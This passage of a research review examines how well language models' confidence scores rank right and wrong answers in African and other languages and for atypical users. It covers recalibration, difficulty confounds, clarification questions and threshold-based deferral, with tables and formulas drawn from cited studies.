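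The result does not hold for every model or task. The extra error was 0.286 for Llama-3.1-8B and almost zero for Qwen2.5-32B. It was also tiny on AfriXNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite when Llama 3 solved maths problems in writing. Outside English, its ECE was 0.24 for verbalised confidence and 0.43 for a score based on token probabilities. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* found, like Grimbly, that stated numbers were the worst calibrated kind of confidence and token probabilities the best, in its case on multiple-choice questions in seven languages.

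### How many questions a model can answer at its English error rate

Grimbly also measures how much a model could answer in each language if it had to be as reliable there as in English. For Qwen2.5-32B, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The model answers every English question and gets 18% wrong, which becomes the limit.
2. Grimbly sorts its answers in an African language by confidence, highest first.
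3. Grimbly looks for the lowest confidence cut-off at which no more than 18% of the accepted answers are wrong.
4. The share of questions above that cut-off is the *coverage at English-level risk*. The rest would go to a person.

For Qwen2.5-32B the result is 7%. Some of the loss is unavoidable, because the model gets only 39 of every 100 African questions right. With a perfect ranking, it could accept those 39 answers plus eight or nine wrong ones before reaching the limit:

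$$\text{highest possible coverage} = \frac{\text{African accuracy}}{\text{English accuracy}} = \frac{0.39}{0.82} \approx 48\%$$

The seven models' average coverage was 7.6% (interval 5.1% to 10.4%), compared with the 50.8% that a perfect ranking would have reached. On a 500-question test, that is 38 answers instead of 254. Low accuracy therefore leaves about half of the questions unanswered, and poor ranking accounts for most of the rest.

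The error limit is loose. Aya-Expanse-8B gets 45% of the English questions wrong, so the limit allows nearly half of its accepted answers in African languages to be wrong, yet its coverage is only 4%. Swahili has the highest coverage of any language, at about 20%, and most languages are below 10%.

African-language confidence does contain some information. When Grimbly ordered the African-language answers by the model's confidence on the English version of each question, coverage fell to 0.2%, and with a random order it was zero. Coverage was also zero with sampling confidence in the three models that Grimbly tested with both ten and forty samples. In those models, even the African-language answers with the highest agreement were wrong more often than the English answers.

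All these figures use a cut-off chosen with the right answers already known. A real service would have to choose its cut-off using other questions and could miss the limit on new ones.

### Why recalibration leaves coverage unchanged

Grimbly then recalibrated each model separately in each language with *Platt scaling*. It adjusts the log-odds of the confidence with two fitted numbers:

$$\text{new log-odds} = a \times \text{old log-odds} + b, \qquad a > 0$$

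Half of the questions were used to fit a and b, and the other half to test the result. Expected calibration error (ECE) for African languages fell from 0.43 to about 0.05, but coverage at English-level risk stayed at 7.5%.

Coverage could not change because a is positive, so an answer that had a higher score than another still has a higher score afterwards. Write f for the correction, p for an answer's confidence and t for the cut-off. Then

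$$p \ge t \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad f(p) \ge f(t)$$

A correction that preserves the order of the confidence scores does not change which sets of answers a cut-off can select. The error rate of a set depends only on which answers it contains, so the best coverage within a given error limit also stays the same, however flexible the correction's curve and however many marked answers were used to fit it.

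Suppose a model gives four answers with confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, and only the second and third are right. If answers are accepted in order of confidence and at most 31% of them may be wrong, the model cannot answer any of the questions. The first answer alone is 100% wrong, the first two are 50% wrong, the first three 33% and all four 50%. Lowering the scores to 0.60, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.40 makes the average confidence equal to the accuracy, but a wrong answer still ranks first. If the two right answers ranked first, the model could answer half of the questions.

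Recalibration is still useful, because a Hausa speaker who sees 35% instead of 80% knows not to rely on the answer. It would also make a system with a fixed cut-off, such as 0.80, hand over many more questions, but raising the cut-off could achieve the same thing.

Better coverage requires a score that ranks the answers differently. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and token-probability confidence normally comes from the last. Zhou and colleagues instead calculated how probable the model's final answer already was at earlier layers. For each language, they averaged these probabilities across the layers that were better calibrated than the last one. On a translated exam test in 15 languages, this raised Llama 3's ranking quality from 0.64 to 0.73 and cut its ECE from 0.224 to 0.060. In a 70-billion-parameter version, ranking quality rose from 0.65 to 0.79.

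Training focused on English may have tuned the last layer to English output. If so, the gain should be smaller for a model trained for many languages. For Aya, which is such a model, ranking quality hardly changed on the exam test and fell slightly on a reading test. The method also needs marked answers in each language and access to the model's internals, which users of commercial models do not have.

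### Are the questions simply harder?

In Grimbly's test, accuracy was about 69% in English and 35% in the African languages. Confidence may separate right answers from wrong ones poorly in Yoruba because a model's confidence estimates are worse in that language. Or the estimates may be just as good, but the questions are harder for the model in Yoruba, and confidence separates right from wrong answers poorly on hard questions in any language.

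Difficulty alone could produce the gap. Suppose half of an English test is easy and half is hard. The model gets 95% of the easy questions right, with a confidence of 0.95 on each, and 45% of the hard ones, with a confidence of 0.60 on each. Its overall accuracy is 70% and its ranking quality is 0.80. That ranking quality comes entirely from the difference in confidence between easy and hard questions. Within each half, every answer has the same confidence, so ranking quality is only 0.5. If all the questions are hard for the model in Yoruba, every answer has the same confidence and overall ranking quality falls to 0.5, even though the model is no worse at separating right answers from wrong ones among equally hard questions.

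Grimbly compared the languages in several ways, scoring each question's difficulty by how many of 5,226 other models had got it wrong in English:

| Comparison | What it holds equal | African minus English ranking quality (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | The questions, apart from translation | −0.216 (−0.233 to −0.198) |
| Only the hardest English questions, as many as it takes to match accuracy | Accuracy | +0.015 (−0.039 to +0.056) |
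| All English questions, with more weight on hard ones | Accuracy | −0.001 (−0.048 to +0.057) |
| Answers within ten bands of English difficulty, averaged | Difficulty in English | −0.191 (−0.209 to −0.172) |

The gap nearly disappears when accuracy is matched, but most of it remains at equal English difficulty. The share that remains ranges from 54% to 91% under other reasonable choices of difficulty score and weighting. The two comparisons differ even more on AfriXNLI, where the African languages do better when accuracy is matched, but most or all of the gap remains at equal English difficulty.

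The gap depends on which English questions remain in the comparison. The lower share of right answers does not cause it by itself, since the gap stayed the same when Grimbly discarded right English answers at random until accuracy matched.

Matching accuracy with hard questions also has this weakness. It compares an ordinary mix of questions in African languages with English questions chosen because models get them wrong, and models answer many of those English questions confidently. On the hardest tenth, English ranking quality is only 0.54. The two sets have the same accuracy for different reasons, since a model may get a simple question in Ewe wrong because it cannot read Ewe. A small gap in this comparison may therefore only mean that confidence is unusually unreliable on the chosen English questions.

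The comparison within difficulty bands uses the same questions in both languages, but a question that is easy in English can be very hard in Ewe. In the four easiest bands, accuracy was 46 to 56 points lower in the African languages than in English. The gap in ranking quality was largest where the gap in accuracy was largest, and close to zero where accuracy was equal. This pattern is consistent with difficulty explaining the gap in ranking quality, but it doesn't settle the question, because accuracy was equal only in bands where the models were close to guessing in both languages. When models are guessing, their confidence can do little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

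To separate the two explanations, we would need questions that a model answers equally well in both languages, with accuracy well above chance and for similar reasons. Grimbly looked at Belebele, a reading test on which models do better. Among the 14 combinations of model and African language with at least 50% accuracy, the African languages were ahead by 0.111 when accuracy was matched. However, this comparison again selects hard English questions, so it has the same weakness.

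Even within one language, a question's difficulty depends on how it was translated. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, gave 25 models the same questions in a human translation and in one by a language model. On a sentence-inference test, the models got 81.2% right with the human translation and 87.1% with the machine translation, compared with 91.2% in English. The machine translation was easier in all 23 combinations of test and language. Tests translated by language models therefore make the gap to English look smaller than it is.

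The first row of the table applies to a person asking questions in Yoruba, because she asks ordinary questions and gets the poorer ranking whatever its cause. Developers need to know the cause to choose between improving the model's knowledge of the language and looking for a better confidence signal. There is some evidence that better accuracy helps. Across all of Grimbly's models and languages, ranking quality rose by about 0.06 for every ten points of accuracy. Translating the African questions into English raised accuracy by nine points and ranking quality by 0.06, roughly in line with that trend. At equal English difficulty, though, translation closed only about a quarter of the gap.

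### How other multilingual studies compare

Three other studies measured both calibration and ranking in several languages. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MlingConf*, compared English with Chinese, Japanese, French and Thai on four sets of questions. The figures from their study are averages over three kinds of confidence:

| Study and model | Ranking quality, English → other languages | ECE, English → other languages |
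|---|---|---|
| Grimbly, seven models | 0.82 → 0.60 | 0.24 → 0.43 |
| Zhou and colleagues, Llama 3 | 0.80 → 0.64 | 0.046 → 0.231 |
| Zhou and colleagues, Qwen3 | 0.82 → 0.73 | 0.121 → 0.137 |
| Xue and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | 0.69 → 0.69 | 0.23 → 0.33 |
| Xue and colleagues, Llama 3.1 | 0.67 → 0.66 | 0.23 → 0.31 |
| Du and colleagues, 25 models | 0.89 → 0.87 | 0.072 → 0.098 in the worst language |

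All of these studies found more calibration error outside English on average. Olmo3, one of the eight model families tested by Zhou and colleagues, was an exception because it was just as badly calibrated in English. Zhou and colleagues also found that, across the 122 languages of Belebele, Llama 3's ranking quality tended to be higher in languages with more text on the web. *Shared Doubt* (2026) tested confidence estimates in six languages on two models with 8 billion parameters, and likewise found the best results in English and worse results in languages less related to it.

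The studies disagree about whether ranking is worse in some languages. Xue and colleagues found it about equally good in all five of their languages, even in Thai, where GPT-3.5's ECE was 0.41. Those languages have far more text than most of Grimbly's, which may explain part of the disagreement, but Zhou and colleagues found worse ranking even in well-resourced languages such as German. The tasks may also matter, since Xue and colleagues mostly used open questions and the other studies mostly used fixed options.

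Du and colleagues found that ranking got only slightly worse in other languages than in English. They tested models with 26 to 57 billion parameters that developers had fine-tuned to return a probability for each option. The models were right about 90% of the time in English, and their accuracy fell by an average of only 3.5 points in other languages, so Grimbly's link between accuracy and ranking would predict a small loss in ranking. Average confidence fell by 1.8 points, about half as much as accuracy. In Swahili, accuracy fell by 7.3 points and confidence by 3.9.

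Here too, averages over models leave out large differences between them. In Tamil, the eight models built on Qwen3.8 lost 13.6 to 17.8 points of accuracy, while the other 17 lost 2.9 to 5.7. Overconfidence grew by 5.3 points in the Qwen3.8 group and by 1.5 points in models built on Gemma 4. Results also differed by question type. Accuracy and confidence both fell by 1.4 points on reasoning questions, but on knowledge questions accuracy fell by 6.5 points and confidence by 3.3.

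Du and colleagues also ran Gemma 4 before any fine-tuning for this task. Its accuracy was 2.8 points lower outside English but its confidence was 0.2 points higher, so its overconfidence grew by 3.0 points. Fine-tuning cut that growth to between 1.1 and 2.1 points but did not reduce the loss of accuracy. Label smoothing did not help, although it had kept smaller models calibrated in languages missing from their tuning data.

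The studies also disagree on whether models are always overconfident outside English. Zhou and colleagues found Llama 3 underconfident in languages other than English, with an average confidence of 36% and an accuracy of 43% over all languages including English. Aya was overconfident in every language, with an average confidence of 77% and an accuracy of 49%. The difference from Grimbly's results may partly come from how confidence is calculated. Grimbly divides the chosen letter's probability by the total for all the option letters, so confidence with four options can never be below 25%. The formula that Zhou and colleagues give spreads probability over the model's whole vocabulary, so a model looks less confident if it gives some probability to words other than the option letters.

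Xue and colleagues had GPT-4 write 1,000 questions about the culture, history and geography of Britain and the US, France, China, Japan and Thailand, and kept the 857 whose translations were consistent. Llama 3.1 generally did best when asked each question in the language of the place it was about. When the model chose the language this way, it reached 79.5% accuracy and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.103, compared with 77.7% and 0.122 for the best single language. Translating everything into English could therefore make confidence less well calibrated on local questions, even if it helps with exam questions.

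None of these comparisons settles the question of difficulty. *Estimating Uncertainty from Reasoning* (Alfarano, Bacciu and colleagues, 2026) studies confidence derived from a model's written reasoning in 22 languages. As Grimbly notes, it holds accuracy fixed only within each language, which does not make English results comparable with Swahili ones.

### Newer commercial models

Most of the models in these studies are small or mid-sized, and GPT-3.5 is old. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial systems closer to the frontier, from OpenAI (gpt-6-luna), Microsoft and Perplexity. The systems had to pick the user's intention from 59 options for 1,000 requests to a voice assistant in 51 languages.

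When a user asked for the time in English, gpt-6-luna chose the right option with a confidence of 0.98. It also chose correctly in Swahili and Javanese, but with confidences of 0.52 and 0.30. Lower confidence is reasonable if the model is wrong more often in those languages, and gpt-6-luna was about equally well calibrated across the 51 languages. Its expected calibration error was 0.040 in English and ranged from 0.022 to 0.057 overall.

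Good calibration again did not make confidence equally useful across languages. Yao and colleagues fitted a separate confidence cut-off for each language, aiming for 5% errors among the accepted answers, and tested it on new requests. The cut-offs accepted 57.8% of gpt-6-luna's answers in English and an average of 40.5% in the other languages, including 9.8% in Javanese. For the other two systems, they accepted 81% and 87% in English, and 63% and 68% in the other languages. These gaps are much smaller than Grimbly's, but recognising a request to play music is also much easier than answering an exam question.

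Yao and colleagues recalculated the results as if every language had 75% right answers, and the gap between languages remained. The recalculation changes how much the right and wrong answers count, but not which questions they come from, so it resembles Grimbly's random discarding and cannot rule out that the requests were harder in some languages.

One test examined whether the gap comes from using translations of English originals. It used 622 requests written by native speakers of 16 African languages and translated into English by human translators. When a system got both versions of a request right, its confidence reached 0.9 more often for the English version, by 25 to 33 percentage points depending on the system. The sample has at most 40 requests per language, but the difference is in the same direction for all three systems.

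The language of the instructions can matter too. Both Grimbly and Yao and colleagues used English instructions in their main tests. When Yao and colleagues translated the question and the descriptions of the options into the user's language, right answers in English still reached 0.9 more often. The difference grew from 8.3 to 18.1 points for gpt-6-luna but hardly changed for the other two systems.

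### Dialects and non-native writing

People who speak the same language also phrase the same question differently. Zhong, Teku and Tandon (2025), in *Prompt Fairness*, had a language model rewrite prompts as if a white man, a white woman, a Black man or a Black woman had asked them. A second model, OpenThinker2-7B, then predicted a person's income range from each version. Its accuracy was 60% for prompts in the supposed style of Black women, 70% for those of white women and white men, and 75% for those of Black men.

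Zhong and colleagues also measured how much the answers varied, using entropy, which is roughly the reverse of sampling confidence. Answers varied most for the prompts attributed to Black women, at 0.28, compared with 0.04 to 0.11 for the other groups. Sampling confidence would have been lowest for the group with the lowest accuracy, as it should be. But we cannot tell from four group averages whether the answers that varied within a group were the wrong ones. The accuracies are all multiples of five points, which would fit a test of only 20 cases per group. In a test that small, the difference between 60% and 70% is two cases.

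The larger problem is that no member of these groups wrote any of the prompts. The study tests how a model reacts to another model's idea of how Black women write, which may be a stereotype. The invented biographies used by Poole-Dayan and colleagues have a similar weakness. A proper test would use questions written by dialect speakers and second-language writers, grade the model's answers, and record its confidence in each one.

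A study of regional languages in Indonesia, cited by Yao and colleagues, compares confidence with correctness. The model's calibration error was no greater in the regional languages than in Indonesian, but the area under its risk-coverage curve was larger, which suggests that its confidence was worse at ranking errors. That area also grows when accuracy falls, so the result may partly reflect more mistakes rather than poorer ranking.

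## When the question does not reveal that the user is atypical

Many atypical users type the same words as everyone else, so the model lacks the clues it would get from a question in Swahili or a note that mentions a patient's religion. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot how much of a common medicine an adult can take in a day. Fifty of them have kidney disease and need a much smaller dose, because the kidneys remove this medicine from the blood, but nobody mentions their kidneys. The model gives everyone the standard dose, which is right for 950 people and wrong for 50.

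### The same words get the same confidence

As with the man who did not mention his heart disease, the model cannot give these 50 people a different score from the rest. The best calibrated score is the average over everyone who sends the same text. With g standing for each group of askers:

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{text}) = \sum_g P(g \mid \text{text}) \times P(\text{right} \mid \text{text}, g)$$

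Here that is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95. This score is 95 points too high for people with kidney disease and 5 points too low for everyone else. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this problem input uncertainty and notes that even a "perfect model" cannot resolve it.

Whether the 0.95 misleads someone depends on what they know. For a person with undiagnosed kidney disease, it is about the best estimate anyone could give. A person who knows that kidney disease changes the dose will ignore it. The score misleads people who know they have kidney disease but not that it changes the dose. A short note saying so would help them more than any adjustment to the score. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) has similar cases, in which a reply that is harmless for most people puts a pregnant user or someone with alcohol use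 disorder at risk.

The right score also depends on where the question is asked. If a kidney clinic runs the same chatbot and 60% of its users have the disease, the right confidence for the same answer is 0.40. The question doesn't contain this information, so the clinic would have to supply it. Partial clues help a little. If a user mentions being 80, and 30% of the 80-year-olds who ask have kidney disease, the score should fall to 0.70. That is still 70 points too high for those with the disease, and now 30 points too low for those without it.

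Most confidence signals would not produce the 0.95. A model that gives the standard dose ten times out of ten has a sampling confidence of 1, because sampling confidence measures how often the answers agree, not how many askers the answer suits. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026), which deals with medical questions, cites evidence that the usual methods get significantly worse when a question is ambiguous. *MAQA* (2024) found that ranking quality declined less on ambiguous questions than on questions with several right answers. Neither result covers the dosing question, which does not look ambiguous.

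### When the user does mention the circumstance

If the user writes "I have kidney disease" and still gets the standard dose with a confidence of 0.95, the model has made a different kind of mistake. The prompt now differs from everyone else's, so a better model could give a different answer or lower confidence. Training and recalibration can reduce such errors, as they can when a prompt states someone's identity.

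In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for advice on health and money without giving any details about the user. Another model, o3, rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for each of several invented users, whose profiles came from people working in healthcare and finance. The same answers scored about 5 for a generic user and about 3 for highly vulnerable ones.

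Next, the researchers added one, three or five facts about the user to the prompt. The score for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4, about a point below the rating without user details. The models may not have used the facts they were given, or the remaining facts in the 14-item profiles may have mattered. The study can't separate these explanations. It also measures safety, not confidence, and no human experts checked the ratings.

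Users may have a fair idea of which facts about themselves to mention. For each topic, Kempermann and colleagues had 100 regular chatbot users rank the 14 facts by how likely they would be to include them, and had professionals rank the same facts by relevance to safe advice. The two groups' top five lists shared an average of 4.5 facts for health and 3.75 for finance. But these are general facts such as income and debt, and people may disclose less in practice than they expect to. The rankings don't show that a kidney patient would think to mention the disease when asking about a painkiller.

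A chatbot could instead attach everything it remembers about a user to every question, but the extra text can make some answers less accurate. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words in front of exam questions. GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by less than a point on each of four tests. But on one of them, MMLU-Pro, accuracy fell by about 10 points on the worst-affected tenth of the questions and rose on others. For Mistral Large 3, the fall was 47 points. The effect tended to grow with the length of the added text, which is a reason to supply one relevant fact rather than a long history.

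### Questions with the subject removed

Sadi and colleagues measured what models do when a question lacks something it needs. They took 142 factual questions and wrote a second version of each without its *referent*, the person or thing the question is about. A question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Five open models answered both versions:

| | Complete question | Referent missing |
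|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 59.9% | 31.8% |
| Wrong answer | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Request for clarification, or no answer | 1.7% | 33.7% |
| Errors among attempted answers | 39.1% | 52.0% |
| Wrong answers with a hedge | 22.3% | 27.3% |
| Right answers with a hedge | 8.2% | 16.4% |

The five models asked for clarification between 31.7% and 35.9% of the time. Otherwise they guessed, and seldom indicated that they were guessing. The small rise in hedging on wrong answers could be chance. Hedging on right answers doubled, so the additional hedges did little to distinguish wrong answers from right ones. Only 27 of the 471 attempted answers to incomplete questions (5.7%) stated an assumption or mentioned that something was missing. The researchers found these by searching for set phrases, so they may have missed a few.

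The study also shows how easily a test can penalise the right behaviour. Both raters had marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers, and they agreed so closely that the usual check for disagreement between raters did not reveal the problem. The researchers later reclassified 247 replies, nearly all to incomplete questions.

A missing referent, as in "this chief", is easier to notice than a missing fact about the user. The dosing question seems complete, so models would probably ask about kidneys less than a third of the time. Guessing is also less risky in the dosing case, because the default answer suits 95% of askers. The models had instructions to answer "accurately and concisely", and their reasoning was switched off or at its lowest setting, which may have discouraged them from asking.

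### Missing clinical information

Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, come closer to the medical case. They gave five models 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams and asked how confident the models were in each answer. In one experiment, they added warnings, the strongest of which said that the information might not be enough for a definite diagnosis. In the other, they replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer".

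| Model | Average confidence, no warning → strongest warning | Average confidence, right option deleted | Chose "insufficient information" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% → 79.8% | 69.1% | 19.2% |
| GPT-4o | 90.9% → 89.5% | 86.3% | 38.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.1% → 86.0% | 87.1% | 36.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 90.8% → 89.5% | 97.0% | 15.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 98.7% → 97.1% | 99.8% | 23.8% |

The warnings in the first experiment were false because the researchers had removed nothing from the questions. Each model's accuracy under the strongest warning was within about 2.5 points of its accuracy without a warning, so a well-calibrated model should have kept its confidence roughly the same. Tahermazandarani and colleagues instead regard the models' stable confidence as a failure to account for uncertainty.

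The second experiment is more worrying because confidence stayed high when every ordinary option was wrong. Only GPT-5's confidence fell substantially, by 12 points, and Llama's rose. But "insufficient information" is an odd description of these questions, because they still contained all the facts needed to answer them. GPT-5 had answered 83% of them correctly when the right option was included. A doctor would want to reply that the answer was not on the list, but the models had no such option.

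Neither experiment removes a fact about a patient from the question. A direct test would take cases in which kidney disease changes the right dose, delete the mention of the disease, and compare the model's confidence before and after. If the model stayed 99% confident when its answer was right for only 95% of patients who fit the edited description, it would be slightly overconfident on average, but it would be 99% confident in a wrong dose for the other 5%.

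### Which court, and which country?

Legal questions often depend on where the user lives. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024), the earliest large study of this kind, tested four models with questions about real US court cases. The models made the fewest errors on Supreme Court cases and the most on cases from district courts, where most lawsuits begin. Among the regional appeals courts, they did best on the one that covers California and worst on the one in Washington, D.C., even though lawyers consider it especially influential.

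Dahl and colleagues also measured calibration, using the agreement between ten sampled answers and the model's main answer. They conclude that it was worse for lower courts, but their results are mixed. When GPT-4 had to name the judge who wrote an opinion, the calibration error was largest for the Supreme Court. They report that all four models were overconfident, so accuracy plus ECE again gives a rough average confidence:

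| Court | Answers without an error | ECE | Implied confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court | 20.1% | 0.443 | 64% |
| Appeals courts | 4.6% | 0.349 | 40% |
| District courts | 7.8% | 0.302 | 38% |

GPT-4 was much less confident about the obscure cases, and its confidence fell by more than its accuracy, partly because its accuracy had little room to fall. But 40% confidence is still far too high for answers that are right 5% of the time. The models are also old. Every question named the case, which was a clue that the case was obscure, so these are errors on rare inputs rather than identical ones.

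In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) rewrote 100 requests for legal advice from Reddit to remove any clue to the location. They then told three models from late 2024 that the events took place in Los Angeles, London or Sydney, changing nothing else. Two lawyers checked the laws that the models cited. The models described the law wrongly in 45% of the answers for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney. All 32 answers that relied on the tenancy law of New South Wales, the state that includes Sydney, contained an error.

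Confidence was somewhat useful when the question stated the place. Curran and colleagues asked each question ten times and found that the error rate fell as more of the ten answers were identical, with a rank correlation of −0.89. This correlation uses the error rate at each level of agreement, from one matching answer to ten, so it makes the link look stronger than it is for individual answers. They don't report it separately by city, so it is unclear whether a tenant in Sydney could rely on agreement as much as one in Los Angeles.

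When the user names no country, the model has to choose one or avoid choosing. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, gave seven models 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as unemployment insurance, in English and in Chinese. Without further instructions, the replies divided as follows:

| Models and language | US rules only | Chinese rules only | Several countries | No particular country |
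|---|---|---|---|---|
| US models, English | 29.2% | 0.4% | 35.0% | 34.6% |
| US models, Chinese | 0.8% | 42.9% | 7.5% | 48.8% |
| Chinese models, English | 16.1% | 7.8% | 61.1% | 13.3% |
| Chinese models, Chinese | 1.1% | 61.7% | 18.9% | 17.8% |

The models used the language of the prompt to guess the user's country. That guess is sensible for most people who write in Chinese, but it gives someone who has moved from Shanghai to Berlin the wrong country's rules. A model that also based its confidence on the language would be most confident where the guess is usually right, so it would give its answer to the emigrant the same high score as its answers to people in Shanghai.

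The prompts are terse noun phrases, and real questions depend on the country less often. In *WildSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on questions that people had asked chatbots in English. When the question gave no hint of a country, about 9% of answers defaulted to US laws, institutions or customs. With web search, the figure was 13%. A language model graded the answers, and across all the study's criteria it missed about a quarter of the failures that human annotators had found.

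### Asking, giving a conditional answer or stating the assumption

A model that cannot tell who is asking can still reply in a way that works for more people. In the dosing example it has three options:

| Reply | What the 950 typical users have to do | What the 50 others get | How often models did something similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about kidney disease first | Answer a question | The right dose | 33.7% of incomplete questions (Sadi and colleagues) |
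| Give both doses, with the condition for each | Read another sentence | The right dose, if they know they have the disease | 7.5% to 61.1% of replies compared countries (Wang and Suresh) |
| Say that the dose assumes healthy kidneys | Read a few more words | A warning, but no dose | 5.7% of attempted answers (Sadi and colleagues) |

Each option also fixes the confidence score. After a user answers the question about kidneys, the model can give a score for people with the same answer. A conditional answer such as "With healthy kidneys, the limit is this much" is true or false regardless of who reads it, so a confidence of 0.99 can be right for all 1,000 askers. The kidney patient then sees a high score on a statement that plainly doesn't apply to them.

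The last column shows how often models reply in these ways, not whether users benefit. The closest thing to a measurement of benefit comes from Kempermann and colleagues, who found that the safety score rose by almost one point when they put facts about the user in the prompt. A chatbot could at best gain about as much by asking the user for those facts.

A developer can easily suppress all three by asking for short answers. When Wang and Suresh told the models to answer "directly and concisely", the share of the Chinese models' English replies that compared several countries fell from 61.1% to 26.7%. When the researchers asked for a single answer, comparisons almost disappeared, and 74.5% of all English replies used US rules. Most tests of confidence also require a single answer, so they rule out the replies that would help an atypical user most.

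### The cost to everyone else

The main objection to asking is that it burdens people who don't need it. In the dosing example, the model has to put 20 questions to users for every wrong dose it prevents. If the disease affected one asker in a thousand, it would need 1,000. Write s for the share of askers for whom the default answer is wrong, L for the harm of a wrong answer and c for the nuisance of answering a question. If asking always leads to the right answer, it is worthwhile when

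$$s \times L > c$$

At s = 5%, asking the user a question is worthwhile only if a wrong answer is more than 20 times as bad as having to answer the question. A dangerous dose easily meets that condition, but a poor film recommendation doesn't. The calculation gets harder when many circumstances matter. A dose can depend on age, weight, pregnancy, liver disease and other medicines, and a chatbot that asked about each would soon lose its users. One open question about health conditions and other medicines would cover much of this, though people might forget to mention something.

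Asking can also burden the people it is supposed to help. Wang and Suresh point out that newcomers and international students may not know the official terms they would need for a useful reply. Some people would rather not tell a chatbot about their health, and a conditional answer doesn't require them to.

The best reply therefore depends on the number of possible answers. A reply can mention one exception, such as kidney disease, in a sentence. It can't list the unemployment insurance rules of nearly 200 countries, but the model can ask for the user's country in a few words. Wang and Suresh recommend asking or giving a brief warning about scope, and say that a model that answers for one country should name it at the start. They have not tested this advice on users.

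### Working out when to ask

A model could limit the burden by asking only when the missing detail would change its answer. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) proposes a way to find out:

1. Generate several clarified versions of the question, such as one for an adult with healthy kidneys and one for an adult with kidney disease.
2. Have the model answer each version.
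3. Measure how much the answers differ between versions.

With entropy as the measure of uncertainty, the total splits into two parts:

$$\text{entropy of the averaged answers} = \text{average entropy within each version} + \text{disagreement between versions}$$

Suppose the model always gives one dose when the question specifies healthy kidneys and another when it specifies kidney disease. If the two versions of the question have equal weight, the combined answers split 50–50, which is an entropy of one bit. The entropy within each version is zero, so the whole bit comes from the missing detail, and asking the user about their kidneys would remove it. If the answers to each version were instead split evenly between the same two doses, the total would still be one bit, but asking would not reduce it. In the first case, repeating the original question would not reveal the need to ask, because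 the model would give the standard dose every time.

More recent work supports the idea on ordinary ambiguous questions. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) reports that, across several models, its estimate of uncertainty from the input tended to be higher for ambiguous questions than for clear ones. It uses this estimate to guide requests for clarification. But methods that generate and answer many versions of a question are slow, and *Mind the Ambiguity* argues that medical chatbots need something faster.

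The method also depends on which versions the model generates. Kidney disease is a well-known reason to change a dose, so a capable model will probably include it. A metabolic disorder that affects one person in 100,000 may never come up, in which case all the versions agree and the model has no reason to ask.

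## What follows when systems and people act on the confidence

When a model gives an answer and a confidence score without asking anything, software or a reader must decide what to do with them. Software usually passes answers that score below a threshold to a person. The developer picks the lowest threshold that meets an error target on a set of answers already marked right or wrong.

### One threshold, two groups

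Suppose 9,000 typical and 1,000 atypical users each ask one question. The model uses only three confidence levels, and the developer will tolerate an error rate of up to 5% among accepted answers.

| Confidence | Typical users | Atypical users | Errors, both groups together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6,000 answers, 180 wrong | 400 answers, 120 wrong | 4.7% |
| 80% | 2,000 answers, 300 wrong | 300 answers, 120 wrong | 18.3% |
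| 60% | 1,000 answers, 400 wrong | 300 answers, 150 wrong | 42.3% |

Accepting the answers at 80% as well would raise the error rate to 8.3%, so the developer accepts only those at 95%. The two groups then fare as follows:

| | Typical users | Atypical users |
|---|---|---|
| Errors without deferral | 9.8% | 39% |
| Errors among accepted answers | 3% | 30% |
| Questions sent to a person | 33% | 60% |
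| Right answers sent to a person, as a share of all questions | 26% | 33% |
| Users left with a wrong answer if the person makes no mistakes | 2% | 12% |

The system meets its target overall but misses it by a factor of six for atypical users, who also wait for a person almost twice as often. Before deferral, their error rate was four times that of typical users, and among the answers accepted with deferral it is ten times as high. Deferral still helps atypical users if the reviewer is good, because it cuts the share who end up with a wrong answer from 39% to 12%. A reviewer who shares the model's blind spot, such as a pharmacist who has never seen the disease, would catch fewer errors.

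### How abstaining can widen gaps

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) first showed in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* that abstaining can raise average accuracy while widening the gaps between groups. They trained image and text classifiers on five datasets that each contain a misleading shortcut. In chest X-rays, for example, many patients with fluid around the lung already have a chest tube, so a model can learn to rely on the tube. It then fails on patients with fluid but no tube, who matter most because they may not have been diagnosed yet.

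Each group in the study is a combination of the right answer and the shortcut, such as "fluid, no device". The worst group is the one with the lowest accuracy before any abstention.

| Dataset | Task | Shortcut | Worst group's accuracy as the threshold rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (202,599 photos) | Hair colour | Gender | Falls |
| Waterbirds (11,788 photos) | Water bird or land bird | Background | Mixed |
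| CheXpert-device (156,848 X-rays) | Fluid around the lung | Support device | Mixed |
| CivilComments (448,000 comments) | Toxic or not | Mention of Christianity | Mixed |
| MultiNLI (412,349 sentence pairs) | Whether one sentence follows from another | Negation words | Rises slowly |

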